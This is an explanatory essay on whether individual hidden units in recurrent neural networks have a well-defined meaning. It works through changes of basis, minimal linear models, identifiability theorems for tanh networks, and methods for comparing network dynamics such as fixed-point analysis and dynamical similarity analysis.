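# Do Individual Hidden Units in Recurrent Models Have a Well-Defined Meaning?

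## Recurrent models, hidden units and changes of basis

A recurrent model processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a list of numbers, called its hidden state, from each step to the next. At each step, it combines the old hidden state with the new input to get the next hidden state, then computes an output from the new state. Recurrent neural networks date from the late 1980s, and engineers have used them mostly for speech, text and other signals that change over time.

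A unit is one entry of the hidden state in the model as written and stored. Researchers often describe a unit by what it seems to track in the input. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Li, 2015) reports a unit that tracks the length of a line of text, and *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) reports one that tracks sentiment. But a model whose hidden state uses different coordinates can often produce the same behaviour, so "this unit tracks X" could be a fact about the model or only about the coordinates used to write it down.

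Most recurrent models share the basic structure that Emami, Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues (2019) describe in *Input-Output Equivalence of Unitary and Contractive RNNs*. The model adds a constant to a weighted sum of the old hidden state and the new input, then applies an activation function such as tanh to each unit to get the new hidden state. A final set of weights, the readout, turns the hidden state into the output. Some architectures carry more than one vector from step to step. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Karpathy and colleagues studied, carries a memory vector and a hidden vector, and "hidden state" here means both together.

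Two models are input-output equivalent if they give the same outputs for every input sequence from the same starting condition. Emami and colleagues point out that the hidden states of such models can still differ. A very small model is enough to show how much they can differ.

### A model with two units

Take a model with one input, one output and no activation function:

x_t = A x_(t−1) + B u_t, and y_t = C x_t

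Here u_t is the input at step t, x_t is the hidden state and y_t is the output. A, B and C are matrices, that is, tables of numbers. To multiply a matrix by a list, go along a row, multiply each entry by the matching entry of the list, and add up the products. Each row gives one number of the result. Let A = [[0.9, 0], [0, 0.5]], where the inner brackets are the rows, and let B = (2, 1) and C = (1, 0.5). Without matrices, the model comes to three lines of arithmetic:

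- new unit 1 = 0.9 × old unit 1 + 2 × input
- new unit 2 = 0.5 × old unit 2 + 1 × input
- output = unit 1 + 0.5 × unit 2

Each unit holds a fading memory of past inputs. Unit 1 loses a tenth of its value per step and unit 2 loses half, and neither affects the other. These independent memories are the model's modes, each with its own decay rate. Layers with a linear state update like this one are called state-space models, and the sequence models S4 and Mamba are built from them.

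Now suppose somebody prefers to store the sum and the difference of the two units. The matrix for that is T = [[1, 1], [1, −1]]. No information is lost, because half the sum of the new numbers gives back the old unit 1 and half their difference gives back the old unit 2. A matrix whose effect can be undone in this way is invertible, and T⁻¹ stands for the matrix that undoes it. Rewriting the hidden state x as Tx and adjusting the weights to match is a change of basis. The adjusted weights are

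A' = T A T⁻¹ = [[0.7, 0.2], [0.2, 0.7]], B' = T B = (3, 1), C' = C T⁻¹ = (0.75, 0.25)

Read from right to left, the formula for A' converts the state back to the old coordinates, applies the old update, and converts the result to the new coordinates. Suppose both models start at zero, receive an input of 1 at the first step, and receive no input after that.

| Step | First model, unit 1 | First model, unit 2 | Second model, unit 1 | Second model, unit 2 | Output of both |
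|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.05 |
| 3 | 1.62 | 0.25 | 1.87 | 1.37 | 1.745 |
| 4 | 1.458 | 0.125 | 1.583 | 1.333 | 1.5205 |

The outputs agree at every step, and this is no accident of the numbers. In the first model, an input of 1 contributes C AᵏB to the output k steps later. In the second it contributes (C T⁻¹)(T Aᵏ T⁻¹)(T B), and each T⁻¹ meets a T and cancels. Since a linear model's response to any input sequence is a sum of such contributions, the two models are input-output equivalent. The argument works for any invertible T and any number of units. (A model that starts from a nonzero state needs that state multiplied by T as well.)

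This is a textbook result in control theory, and it also appears in work on neural sequence models. *Exemplar-Free Continual Learning for State Space Models* (2025) proves it as a lemma in almost exactly the form above. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (2021), the paper that introduced S4, uses this freedom to choose coordinates in which A has a structure that computes quickly. The freedom applies only to the hidden state. *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) notes that changing the basis of the input or output does alter the input-output relation, which makes sense, since the input comes from outside the model and the output is used outside it.

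Unit 1 is the slow memory in the first model, but no single unit is in the second, because both of its units mix the two memories. The second model's second unit also rises from 1 to 1.37 before it starts to fall, so a researcher who plotted it might reasonably call it a delayed-response unit, though nothing in the first model looks like that. The second model still contains the slow memory, but along a direction that doesn't line up with either unit, and half the sum of the two units recovers it exactly.

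A change of basis can also make hidden units easier to interpret. Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, built a recurrent network with no activation function, in which each input symbol selects its own update matrix. They trained one with 35 units to track the nesting depth of two types of brackets, with the output lagging one step behind. Then they looked for a change of basis that would make the hidden states sparse. In the new coordinates, every hidden state had four active entries, two for the counts being output and two for the current counts. Eleven of the 35 dimensions had no noticeable effect on the computation. The rewritten network computes the same thing as the trained one, but it appears to have clear counting units, which someone who saw only the trained network would probably not find.

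Models with the same outputs can also differ in their hidden activity because one has extra units, which is separate from rotating or mixing coordinates. If we add a third unit to the first model, with a readout weight of zero and no influence on the other two, it can track anything without changing the outputs. A minimal model has no state dimension that inputs cannot reach or that has no effect on the outputs. The two-unit model is minimal because both units receive input, both reach the output, and they decay at different rates. If the rates were equal, one unit could replace both. Trained networks usually have more units than they need. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) studied networks with one hidden layer and no recurrence. They proved that a broad class of weight changes that preserve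 the network's function affect its hidden activity only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features.

An activation function restricts the choice of coordinates. If the two-unit model uses tanh, every stored value lies between −1 and 1. Units that receive totals of 2 and 1 store 0.96 and 0.76. A sum unit would then have to store 1.73, which is outside tanh's range. Foerster and colleagues slightly overstate the restriction, as the mildest cases below show, when they say that a change of basis is impossible for other recurrent architectures, because the nonlinearity's effect depends on the basis.

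A privileged basis is one whose axes are treated differently from other axes by something in the architecture or the training. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) contrast layers that have a privileged basis with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. If the embeddings are multiplied by a random invertible matrix and the next weights are adjusted to undo it, every coordinate changes but the model behaves identically. They conclude that asking whether a neuron is interpretable only makes sense in a privileged basis, but warn that having one doesn't guarantee that the model's features line up with it.

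### The ladder of transformations

"Different coordinates" can mean anything from a renumbering of the units to a nonlinear transformation of the whole state space, and most disagreements about units depend on which of these changes are allowed. The table lists the types of change from narrowest to widest, with each type including those above it.

| Rung | An example with two units | What stays the same |
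|---|---|---|
| Reordering | (x₂, x₁) | Each unit's activity, under a new number |
| Signed permutation | (−x₂, x₁) | Each unit's activity, except perhaps its sign |
| Rotation | (0.6x₁ − 0.8x₂, 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂) | Distances and angles between states |
| Any invertible matrix | (x₁ + x₂, x₂) | Straight lines, weighted sums and the decay rates |
| Any smooth invertible map | (x₁, x₂ + x₁²) | Distinct states stay distinct, but straight lines may bend |

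Rotation here includes reflections, as in the orthogonal group, so that it covers all sign flips. Rotations are the first class in this hierarchy that can mix hidden units. The matrix T in the worked example combines a reflection with a stretch by √2, and only the reflection mixes the units.

Three of the rungs come from *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks. The survey also lists uniform scaling and shifts by a constant. A related change, multiplying each unit by its own positive number, matters for networks with the ReLU activation (which replaces negative values with zero). This change is an invertible linear map but generally not a rotation. The ladder does not cover adding units, because every rung keeps the number of units fixed.

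Researchers disagree about how strict a standard to use when comparing two networks. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) describes one-to-one matching of neurons as the most stringent standard of similarity, and it is the only common one in which individual units matter. Klabunde and colleagues recount that Raghu and colleagues argued for a permissive standard that ignores any invertible linear transformation, since a linear layer that follows could reverse it. Kornblith and colleagues objected that if a layer has more units than there are test inputs, all full-rank representations are equivalent under this standard, which includes almost any pair likely to arise in practice. They added that training is sensitive to such transformations even where the final function is not.

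A model's architecture partly determines which transformations of its hidden state are allowed. An allowed transformation preserves both the model's input-output behaviour and the form of its architecture. The two-unit model allows any invertible matrix. It does not allow the smooth map in the last row of the table, because the update would then contain squares and the model would no longer be linear, even though the outputs could still be made to match. An invariant is a quantity that has the same value in every model reachable by allowed transformations. The decay rates 0.9 and 0.5 are invariants of the two-unit model. The value of unit 1 after the first input is not an invariant, because it is 2 in one version and 3 in the other.

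### Three meanings of "well-defined"

People who argue over whether units have a well-defined meaning are often asking different questions.

Someone who asks what a hidden unit means may be asking whether its role can be worked out from the type of architecture and the model's output for every input sequence. In the two-unit model it cannot, because both versions give the same outputs. The same problem occurs in nonlinear networks, where Theiss and colleagues show that networks with surplus units can compute exactly the same function while the patterns of similarity in their hidden activity are nearly uncorrelated.

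Or they may be asking whether the stored weights determine the unit's value. The weights do this almost trivially. Anyone who has A, B and C can calculate unit 1 after any input, and "unit 1 keeps nine tenths of its value at each step" is true of the first model as stored. An experimenter can also ablate the unit, holding it at zero to see how the output changes. These are facts about the stored model, but it remains open whether they also hold for the equivalent model, and whether it matters if they don't.

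The third possibility concerns whether a unit with the same role appears when the same architecture is trained again on the same task from different random starting weights. A fair comparison of the weights should not depend on how the neurons are numbered. The Kempner Institute's *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* compares recurrent networks trained on the same task by their behaviour, dynamics and weights, and uses a distance for the weights that ignores this numbering. On a much smaller scale, Theiss and colleagues trained networks with two ReLU units on XOR, the task of detecting when exactly one of two inputs is on. Random starts led to six distinct networks in two families, and the similarity patterns of one family were nearly uncorrelated with those of the other. The families also computed different functions on inputs outside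 the task, so the task determined neither the networks' full behaviour nor the roles of their units.

Being fixed by behaviour isn't sufficient for repetition across training runs, because two runs can end in different behaviour. It isn't necessary either, because many training methods penalise large weights, and such a penalty can separate models that no input-output test can. The sum of squared weights, for example, is 7.31 in the first version of the two-unit model and 11.685 in the second. But the penalty doesn't always separate such models. If T is divided by √2, so that it reflects without stretching, the sum returns to 7.31 while each unit still mixes both memories. Theiss and colleagues give conditions under which choosing the smallest weights restores a unique geometry of hidden activity in their nonlinear networks, but that geometry consists of distances and angles and doesn't by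 itself single out units.

There are four competing views on whether hidden units have a well-defined meaning. The first is that only facts that hold in every basis are facts about the model, which includes the decay rates but excludes "unit 1 is the slow memory". The second is that the nonlinearity fixes the units, and theorems support it. Albertini and Sontag proved in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks* that for typical recurrent networks with an activation like tanh, behaviour determines the units up to order and sign. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) states the matching result for networks with one hidden layer and no recurrence. The third view is that training gives units their meaning by favouring some coordinates over others that would have worked equally well. The fourth defines a state by the outputs it leads to under every possible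 future input, so two sets of unit values that always lead to the same outputs are the same state.

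## The view that only basis-independent facts have meaning

People use a recurrent model by giving it inputs and reading its outputs, so they can't detect a change of basis that leaves every output the same. On this view, "unit 1 is the slow memory" is like a town's longitude, which depends on measuring from Greenwich. The decay rates of a linear model don't depend on the choice of basis, just as the distance between two towns doesn't depend on where longitude is measured from.

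Counting parameters strengthens the argument. A linear model with n units, one input and one output stores n² + 2n numbers in A, B and C. If the model is minimal, its behaviour depends on only 2n independent quantities, and the remaining n² degrees of freedom correspond to the choice of basis. With 100 units, the model stores 10,200 numbers, but 200 quantities determine its output for every input.

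### One matrix connects any two minimal models

The count rests on a theorem that Rudolf Kalman proved in the early 1960s. As *Identification of linear dynamical systems and machine learning* (2020) states it, a linear model is minimal exactly when it is controllable and observable, and a minimal model is unique up to a change of basis. The worked example showed that every invertible matrix T gives another model with the same behaviour. If the original model is minimal, Kalman's theorem implies that these are the only models of the same size with that behaviour, and that exactly one T produces each of them.

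A model is reachable (control theorists often say controllable) if some sequence of inputs can take it from zero to any state. It is observable if any two different states eventually produce different outputs when given the same inputs. A model with n units is reachable if the columns of B, AB, A²B, ..., Aⁿ⁻¹B span the state space, and observable if the rows of C, CA, CA², ..., CAⁿ⁻¹ do. In the two-unit model, an input of 1 takes the state from zero to (2, 1), and with no further input the next state is (1.8, 0.5). Neither is a multiple of the other, so suitable inputs can combine them into any state. The current output is x₁ + 0.5x₂ and the next, without input, is 0.9x₁ + 0.25x₂. These two outputs determine x₁ and x₂, so the model is also observable.

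*Predictive Holonomy and Minimal Completion of Coarse Dynamics* (2026) gives a short proof of uniqueness, roughly as follows. Take two minimal models with the same response sequence C AᵏB, feed both the same inputs, and pair up the states they reach. The pairing works as long as no state of the first model has two partners in the second. Suppose two input histories take the first model to the same state. The difference between the histories then takes it to zero, and with no further input every later output is zero. Those outputs are sums of terms C AᵏB u, which are the same in both models, so the second model's later outputs are zero too. Since the second model is observable, its state must also be zero, which means that the two histories lead it to the same state.

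The pairing is therefore a well-defined map. It is linear because adding two input histories adds the states they lead to, and it is invertible because the same argument holds with the models swapped. Reachability ensures that every state is paired, so the map is unique.

The two versions of the two-unit model illustrate this. After an input of 1, the first version passes through (2, 1) and then (1.8, 0.5), while the second passes through (3, 1) and then (2.3, 1.3). The only matrix that maps the first pair of states to the second is the sum-and-difference matrix, T = [[1, 1], [1, −1]]. Someone who had both models but didn't know how they were related could therefore recover T from two steps of activity.

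The response sequence alone is also enough to build a model. Placing the responses in a table where each row is the row above shifted by one step gives a Hankel matrix, which begins [[2.5, 2.05], [2.05, 1.745]] for the two-unit model. Each entry C Aⁱ⁺ʲB is the product of an observability part, C Aⁱ, and a reachability part, AʲB. The rank of the matrix is the number of units in a minimal model. *Predictive Holonomy and Minimal Completion of Coarse Dynamics* constructs a working model from any factorization of minimal rank, so choosing a factorization amounts to choosing a basis.

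*Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022) applies the same construction to estimated responses and requires the estimation error to be smaller than the smallest singular value of the true Hankel matrix. (Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions.) For the small matrix above, that value is about 0.038, while the entries are around 2. Fairly modest errors could therefore keep us from detecting a second unit, let alone determining its role.

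The theorem extends to models that switch between several update matrices. *Balanced truncation for linear switched systems* (2013) states that all minimal models of this kind with the same behaviour are isomorphic, which here means that a single matrix converts every update matrix of one model into the corresponding matrix of the other. Foerster and colleagues' bracket-counting network is closely related to these models.

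### What all versions of the model share

A third version of the two-unit model helps separate the invariants from the properties that depend on the basis. Its first unit holds the current output, and its second unit holds the output one step later if no input arrives. The observability test showed that these two numbers determine the state, so this is a valid change of basis. The update matrix becomes [[0, 1], [−0.45, 1.4]].

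| Quantity | As first written | Sum and difference | Output and next output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal of A | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0, 1.4 |
| Input weights B | 2, 1 | 3, 1 | 2.5, 2.05 |
| Readout weights C | 1, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.25 | 1, 0 |
| Eigenvalues of A | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.5 |
| Responses C AᵏB | 2.5, 2.05, 1.745, … | 2.5, 2.05, 1.745, … | 2.5, 2.05, 1.745, … |
| Hankel singular values | 10.85, 0.34 | 10.85, 0.34 | 10.85, 0.34 |

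A diagonal entry of A is the weight from a unit to itself. A change of basis preserves the sum of the diagonal entries, 1.4, but can give either entry any value, so on this view the entry does not measure the length of the unit's memory. For any number d, if pq = d(1.4 − d) − 0.45, the matrix [[d, p], [q, 1.4 − d]] has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, the same as A, so some change of basis turns A into it.

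The infinite Hankel matrix converts a list of past inputs into the list of future outputs, and its singular values measure how strongly the past can affect the future through the hidden state. Past inputs whose squares add up to 1 can produce future outputs whose squares add up to at most 10.85². For the second channel, the maximum is only 0.34². One dimension of memory therefore accounts for nearly all the influence that the past has on the future, and this is true in every basis.

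### Minimal nonlinear models

Most recurrent networks are nonlinear, and the result for nonlinear models is similar but looser. *Nonlinear Controllability and Observability* (Hermann and Krener, 1977) describes how to reduce a continuous-time model in two stages. The first discards states the model can't reach from its starting state, and the second merges states that produce the same outputs for every input. Héctor Sussmann proved that if two models are minimal in this sense and have the same input-output behaviour, they differ only by a diffeomorphism, a smooth invertible map whose inverse is also smooth. His proof covers analytic models, whose equations have a convergent power series around every point, a condition that tanh meets but ReLU doesn't.

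Hermann and Krener also give rank tests like the linear ones, but these check only whether a state differs observably from its neighbours. For models that are minimal in this local sense, behaviour determines the number of state dimensions but little else. Suppose one model stores an angle as a point on a circle, another stores the total amount of turning as a point on a line, and the outputs depend only on the angle. The two models behave identically, but no smooth invertible map turns the line into the circle.

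*Discrete-time polynomial systems with inputs and outputs* (2026) proves a close analogue for systems that run in discrete steps, as recurrent networks do. If the equations are polynomials, a given behaviour has a canonical model, and exactly one isomorphism connects any two such models. A tanh network isn't polynomial, so the result doesn't settle the tanh case.

A map that is smooth in both directions preserves the number of fixed points, which are states that the update leaves unchanged. It also preserves the eigenvalues of the linear approximation at each fixed point, because close to a point a smooth map acts like a matrix. If maps only had to be continuous in both directions, even decay rates would count as notation, because raising x to the power 6.58 while keeping its sign would turn a memory that retains 0.9 of its value per step into one that retains about 0.5 (0.9^6.58 ≈ 0.5).

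Anyone who holds that only basis-independent facts have meaning has to say which transformations they mean, and the uniqueness theorems don't determine that choice. Sussmann's theorem relates two models that already exist. It doesn't imply that every smooth map of a tanh network produces another tanh network, and usually the result isn't one.

### Coordinate-free interpretability

In his essay *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth explored the most permissive form of this view, which allows any smooth, reversible change of coordinates at each layer of a network. He treated the network as a sequence of layer states. Under this view, a tool for interpreting the network should assign the same meaning to the same structure in any coordinates.

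Very few facts about a network hold in every coordinate system. Near any given state, the only invariant of the function from one layer to the next is the rank of its matrix of derivatives. In Wentworth's example, a function between two 512-dimensional layers passes through a 22-dimensional summary, and this bottleneck exists in all coordinates. Over larger regions, topology is also invariant, such as whether the inputs that lead to a given value form a line or a circle.

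Wentworth doesn't think this is enough. He guesses that low-dimensional summaries would enable a bit less than half of interpretability, and that other topological facts would add a small amount. The loss of sparsity bothers him most. With complete freedom, some choice of coordinates makes any network sparse, so finding a sparse description is no longer evidence of anything. He looks for a way to restrict the choice of coordinates using the data, the training process, or the distribution of the initial weights, and considers the last most promising. Under that restriction, a sparse description that no longer holds after a tiny change in the weights would not count. One commenter objected that activation functions such as ReLU already privilege the standard axes. Wentworth replied that they don't once nonlinear changes of coordinates are allowed.

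His pessimism applies only partly to recurrent models. In a feedforward network, the states before and after a layer can have unrelated coordinates. In a recurrent model, the hidden state from one step is the input to the next, so the same T has to apply on both sides of the update. With a separate matrix for each side, we could turn the A of the two-unit model into the identity matrix, and only its rank of 2 would stay the same. With T on one side and T⁻¹ on the other, the eigenvalues stay the same too. The coordinate-free approach can therefore describe a recurrent model's decay rates, fixed points and cycles.

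### Explaining a network by its fixed points

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues show how much basis-independent facts can explain. They trained four recurrent architectures, including LSTMs and plain recurrent networks, to classify reviews from three datasets as positive or negative. Plots of individual units seemed impossible to interpret, so they studied the hidden state as a whole.

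They searched for fixed points by starting from many states that the trained network visits and minimising the squared distance between each state and its successor under zero input. For each architecture they found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a curve. Positive words pushed the state towards one end, negative words pushed it towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it. Between informative words the state stayed more or less where it was, so the curve was an approximate line attractor, and position along it gave a running total of sentiment.

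Near each fixed point h*, they replaced the network by a linear model. In that model, a word x still affects the hidden state k steps later by the sum, over all modes, of

λᵏ r (ℓ · Jx)

Here Jx is the immediate push the word gives to the state. The left eigenvector ℓ measures how much of the push enters the mode, the right eigenvector r is the direction in which the mode moves the state, and λ is the eigenvalue. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest mode lasted for about 1,000 words and the next two for about 100. The average review had about 175 words, so only a few modes could carry information from beginning to end. The result shows that a network can have a clear mechanism for sentiment without anybody assigning a meaning to a single unit. This is consistent with Radford and colleagues' sentiment unit, which came from a different network trained to predict text.

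Some of this evidence depends more on the basis than the rest. The eigenvalues at an exact fixed point don't depend on it, and neither does a word's contribution to the output of the linear model. But Maheswaranathan and colleagues also report that two or three principal components explain about 90% of the variance in hidden activity, and stretching one axis would change that figure. It would also change the list of approximate fixed points, because the cutoff is a squared distance. Both results stay the same under rotations, but not under every invertible matrix.

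Neuroscience offers another reason to look beyond single units. Recordings show that individual neurons can change what they respond to over time while behaviour stays stable, which is called representational drift. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues, 2025) models this with recurrent networks whose computation takes place in a few latent variables, each a weighted sum of many units. In the paper's simulations, the dynamics of these variables stay stable even after almost all the units have changed what they encode. But the latent variables have the same ambiguity as the units of a linear model, since any invertible matrix turns one valid set into another. Drift also shows only that the computation didn't depend on a unit keeping its role, not that the unit had no role on the day of the recording.

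### Measuring whether two networks share their dynamics

Fixed points leave much of the state space undescribed. Ghalambor, Fakharian and colleagues (2024) describe earlier findings that trained recurrent networks differ in geometry but share the same fixed-point topology. They add that linear approximations around those points don't capture the global dynamics, and they use a method that compares whole trajectories.

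The method is dynamical similarity analysis, or DSA, which Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Beyond Geometry*. It takes time series from two systems and embeds each in a higher-dimensional space, typically by adding delayed copies of the signal. In that space a linear model can predict the next step fairly well even if the original system is nonlinear. DSA fits such a model to each system and compares the two update matrices F and G:

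distance = the minimum, over all rotations Q, of ‖F − Q G Q⁻¹‖

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. In *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation needed to search for Q and automated the choice of the number of dimensions. They report that their version is unaffected by deformations of a ring attractor that preserve its topology, and that it detects when the ring turns into a line. They describe it as insensitive to arbitrary coordinate choices.

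The formula itself disregards only differences due to rotation, counting reflections as rotations. Applied directly to the update matrices of the two-unit model, it gives a distance of 0 between the original and the sum-and-difference version, because a rotation relates their matrices. It gives a distance of about 1.29 between the original and the output-and-next-output version, although all three models behave identically. DSA fits its matrices to embedded data and doesn't read them off the weights, so this calculation tests only the comparison step.

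Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) make the same objection in general form in *Beyond DSA*. They count two systems as equivalent if some one-to-one relabelling of states turns one update rule into the other. Many relabellings don't correspond to a rotation of the fitted matrices, so DSA can report a large distance between equivalent systems. It can also miss real differences. They describe two systems, one built on infinite sequences of two symbols and the other on infinite sequences of three, whose linear representations match exactly under an infinite-dimensional rotation. The first has 2·2ⁿ states that recur after n steps and the second has 2·3ⁿ. Relabelling can't change those numbers, so the systems aren't equivalent. *A Spectral-Grassmann Wasserstein metric for operator representations of dynamical systems* (2025) mentions work showing that equivalent systems have identical spectra, but this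 example shows that systems with identical spectra aren't always equivalent.

Their alternative searches only over transformations that come from relabelling states. In one test they described the same ten systems with two different sets of measurements and checked whether the distances between systems stayed the same. The correlation with the reference distances was 0.977 for their method and 0.671 for DSA. The difference is clear, but they had given their method a family of relabellings that contained the correct one. Nobody would know which family to supply for a real pair of trained networks. Their advice to match the measure to the kind of equivalence a claim requires is more durable than this result.

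DSA also leaves out inputs. In *InputDSA*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2025) point out that it can classify two similar systems as different merely because they receive different inputs. Their method separates the recurrent dynamics from the effect of the input. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) applies this method to networks with fixed random recurrent weights. It fits an A and a B to each network and compares the matrices from the reachability test, which are made up of B, AB, A²B and so on. The comparison is again up to rotation, so two minimal models that differ only by a stretch could still come out as different.

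### Do linear models have natural coordinates?

One could reply that some coordinates are better than others, and that the true units of a linear model are its modes. For example, the two-unit model as first written keeps its two memories separate, while the sum-and-difference version mixes them for no good reason.

If all the eigenvalues are different, the modes are unique up to order and scale. The scale is not fixed because doubling a unit's input weight and halving its readout weight leaves the model's outputs unchanged, but the product of the two weights is invariant. For the two-unit model, the products are 2 and 0.5, which are the coefficients in the response sequence 2 × 0.9ᵏ + 0.5 × 0.5ᵏ. Someone who believes that only basis-independent facts have meaning can accept all of this, because a mode is a direction in the state space that anyone can compute in any basis. Whether a stored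 unit lines up with that direction is a separate question.

Complex eigenvalues weaken the reply. They come in pairs, and each pair describes a decaying oscillation, which takes two real units to represent. The plane in which the state circles is unique, but no pair of axes within it is better than another. Repeated eigenvalues can remove the preference for any one basis. If a model has two inputs, two outputs and A = [[0.9, 0], [0, 0.9]], every direction is a mode, and TAT⁻¹ equals A for every invertible T. Other matrices with a repeated eigenvalue, such as [[0.9, 1], [0, 0.9]], have too few modes to form a basis.

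Eigenvalues that are merely close together can also cause trouble. The matrix [[0.9, 1], [0, 0.89]] has two distinct modes, along (1, 0) and (1, −0.01), but they are less than one degree apart. Writing the state (0, 1) in terms of them takes 100 of the first and −100 of the second, so the state has a huge component in the slow mode that the other mode almost cancels. Changing the zero in the corner to −0.0001 turns the two real eigenvalues into the complex pair 0.895 ± 0.009i, and the separate memories disappear. Yet the model's behaviour barely changes. If it starts at (0, 1), its first unit after ten steps is 3.681 instead of 3.686. This matters for trained networks, since Maheswaranathan and colleagues needed separate left and right eigenvectors because the modes of their linear approximations weren't orthogonal.

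Engineers also use canonical coordinates that differ from the modes. One textbook form is the output-and-next-output version. Another, the balanced form, ranks directions by their Hankel singular values and is unique up to signs when those values are all different. In the balanced form of the two-unit model, the first unit is about 0.70x₁ + 0.12x₂, a mixture of the slow and the fast memory. The modes are useful for studying how long information lasts, and the balanced form for studying which part of the state matters most for future outputs.

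## The view that the nonlinearity fixes the units

The modes and the balanced form are both reasonable ways to write a linear model, and we can't choose between them by looking at the model's outputs. With an activation function, the choice of units can change the output. Suppose we apply tanh to each unit of the two-unit model at every update, so that x_t = tanh(A x_(t−1) + B u_t), and do the same to the sum-and-difference version, keeping all weights unchanged. After an input of 1, the first version's units hold tanh(2) and tanh(1), and its output is 0.964 + 0.5 × 0.762 = 1.345. The second version's output is 0.75 × tanh(3) + 0.25 × tanh(1) = 0.937.

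| First input | Both linear versions | tanh, as first written | tanh, sum and difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.024997 | 0.024993 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.2472 | 0.2434 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.345 | 0.937 |
| 10 | 25 | 1.500 | 1.000 |

For very small inputs, tanh is almost a straight line and the two versions are hard to tell apart. For larger inputs, mixing the units clearly changes the outputs, so the sum-and-difference matrix is no longer an allowed transformation. This is the basis for the view that the nonlinearity fixes the units. The main support for this view comes from theorems that the mathematicians Francesca Albertini and Eduardo Sontag proved in 1992 and 1993.

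### Behaviour determines the units up to order and sign

Albertini and Sontag studied recurrent networks of the form

x_t = D x_(t−1) + s(A x_(t−1) + B u_t), and y_t = C x_t

The activation function s acts on each unit separately. The matrix D is diagonal, so each unit can carry over a fixed share of its own old value without passing it through s. Setting D to zero gives the plain recurrent network. Every network's hidden state starts at zero. The activation s must be smooth and odd, meaning that s(−x) = −s(x). It also needs a nonzero slope at zero, infinitely many nonzero derivatives there, and a slope that goes to zero for large inputs. Tanh meets all these requirements.

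The theorem applies to two networks that both satisfy four conditions:

- Every unit receives some input directly.
- No two units have the same input weights, or weights that differ only in sign.
- Every unit has a nonzero readout weight to at least one output.
- The pair (A + D, B) is controllable, meaning that a linear model with update matrix A + D and input weights B would be reachable.

If two such networks give the same outputs for every input sequence, they have the same number of units, and a signed permutation turns one into the other. Both tanh versions of the two-unit model meet the conditions.

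A network violates the conditions only if its weights satisfy certain polynomial equations, such as b₁² = b₂², so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution meet the conditions with probability one. Trained weights aren't drawn at random, however, and a trained network may contain redundant units that violate the conditions.

The n units can be ordered in n! ways and their signs chosen in 2ⁿ ways, so 2ⁿ × n! equivalent versions of the network remain. A network with two units has 8 versions. Its input weights can be (2, 1), (−2, 1), (2, −1) or (−2, −1), or any of these pairs reversed, provided the other weights change to match. The linear model has infinitely many equivalent versions. With 100 units, its behaviour determines only 200 quantities. The behaviour of a typical tanh network of the same size with D = 0 determines all 10,200 stored numbers, up to the order and signs of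 the units.

Albertini and Sontag, in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, a companion paper on continuous-time networks, give a short argument for why only signed permutations remain. A change of basis T preserves the form of the network if s(Tx) = T s(x), so that it makes no difference whether s comes before or after T. Suppose one row of T mixes two units with nonzero weights t₁ and t₂. Then

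s(t₁x₁ + t₂x₂) = t₁ s(x₁) + t₂ s(x₂)

Differentiating with respect to x₁ and dividing by t₁ shows that the slope of s at t₁x₁ + t₂x₂ equals its slope at x₁. Doing the same with x₂ and t₂ shows that this slope also equals the slope at x₂. So s has the same slope at any two points, which makes it a straight line. If s is curved, each row of T can therefore contain only one nonzero number λ, which must satisfy s(λx) = λ s(x). For tanh, λ must be 1 or −1.

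This argument rules out mixing by a matrix, but not the possibility that two networks behave identically without any matrix connecting them. Under suitable assumptions, Sussmann's theorem about minimal nonlinear models gives a smooth map between them. Albertini and Sontag remark that it isn't clear how to get from such a map to a signed permutation, and they work from the outputs instead.

### How the outputs reveal the weights

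The discrete-time proof recovers B and C first, then D, then A. The network starts at zero and receives a single input u. If the network has one input channel and one output channel, its first output is the sum over all units of c s(bu), where b is the unit's input weight and c is its readout weight. Each unit contributes a copy of s, rescaled horizontally by b and vertically by c. For the two-unit model, the sum is tanh(2u) + 0.5 tanh(u).

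Albertini and Sontag use the fact that copies of s with different positive input weights are linearly independent, meaning that a weighted sum of them is zero for every u only if all its coefficients are zero. If two networks have the same first response, the difference between their responses is zero for every u, so each term from one network must cancel a term from the other. Two terms that cancel must have the same b and c, or have both with the opposite sign, because −c s(−bu) = c s(bu), so the pairing of terms is the signed permutation.

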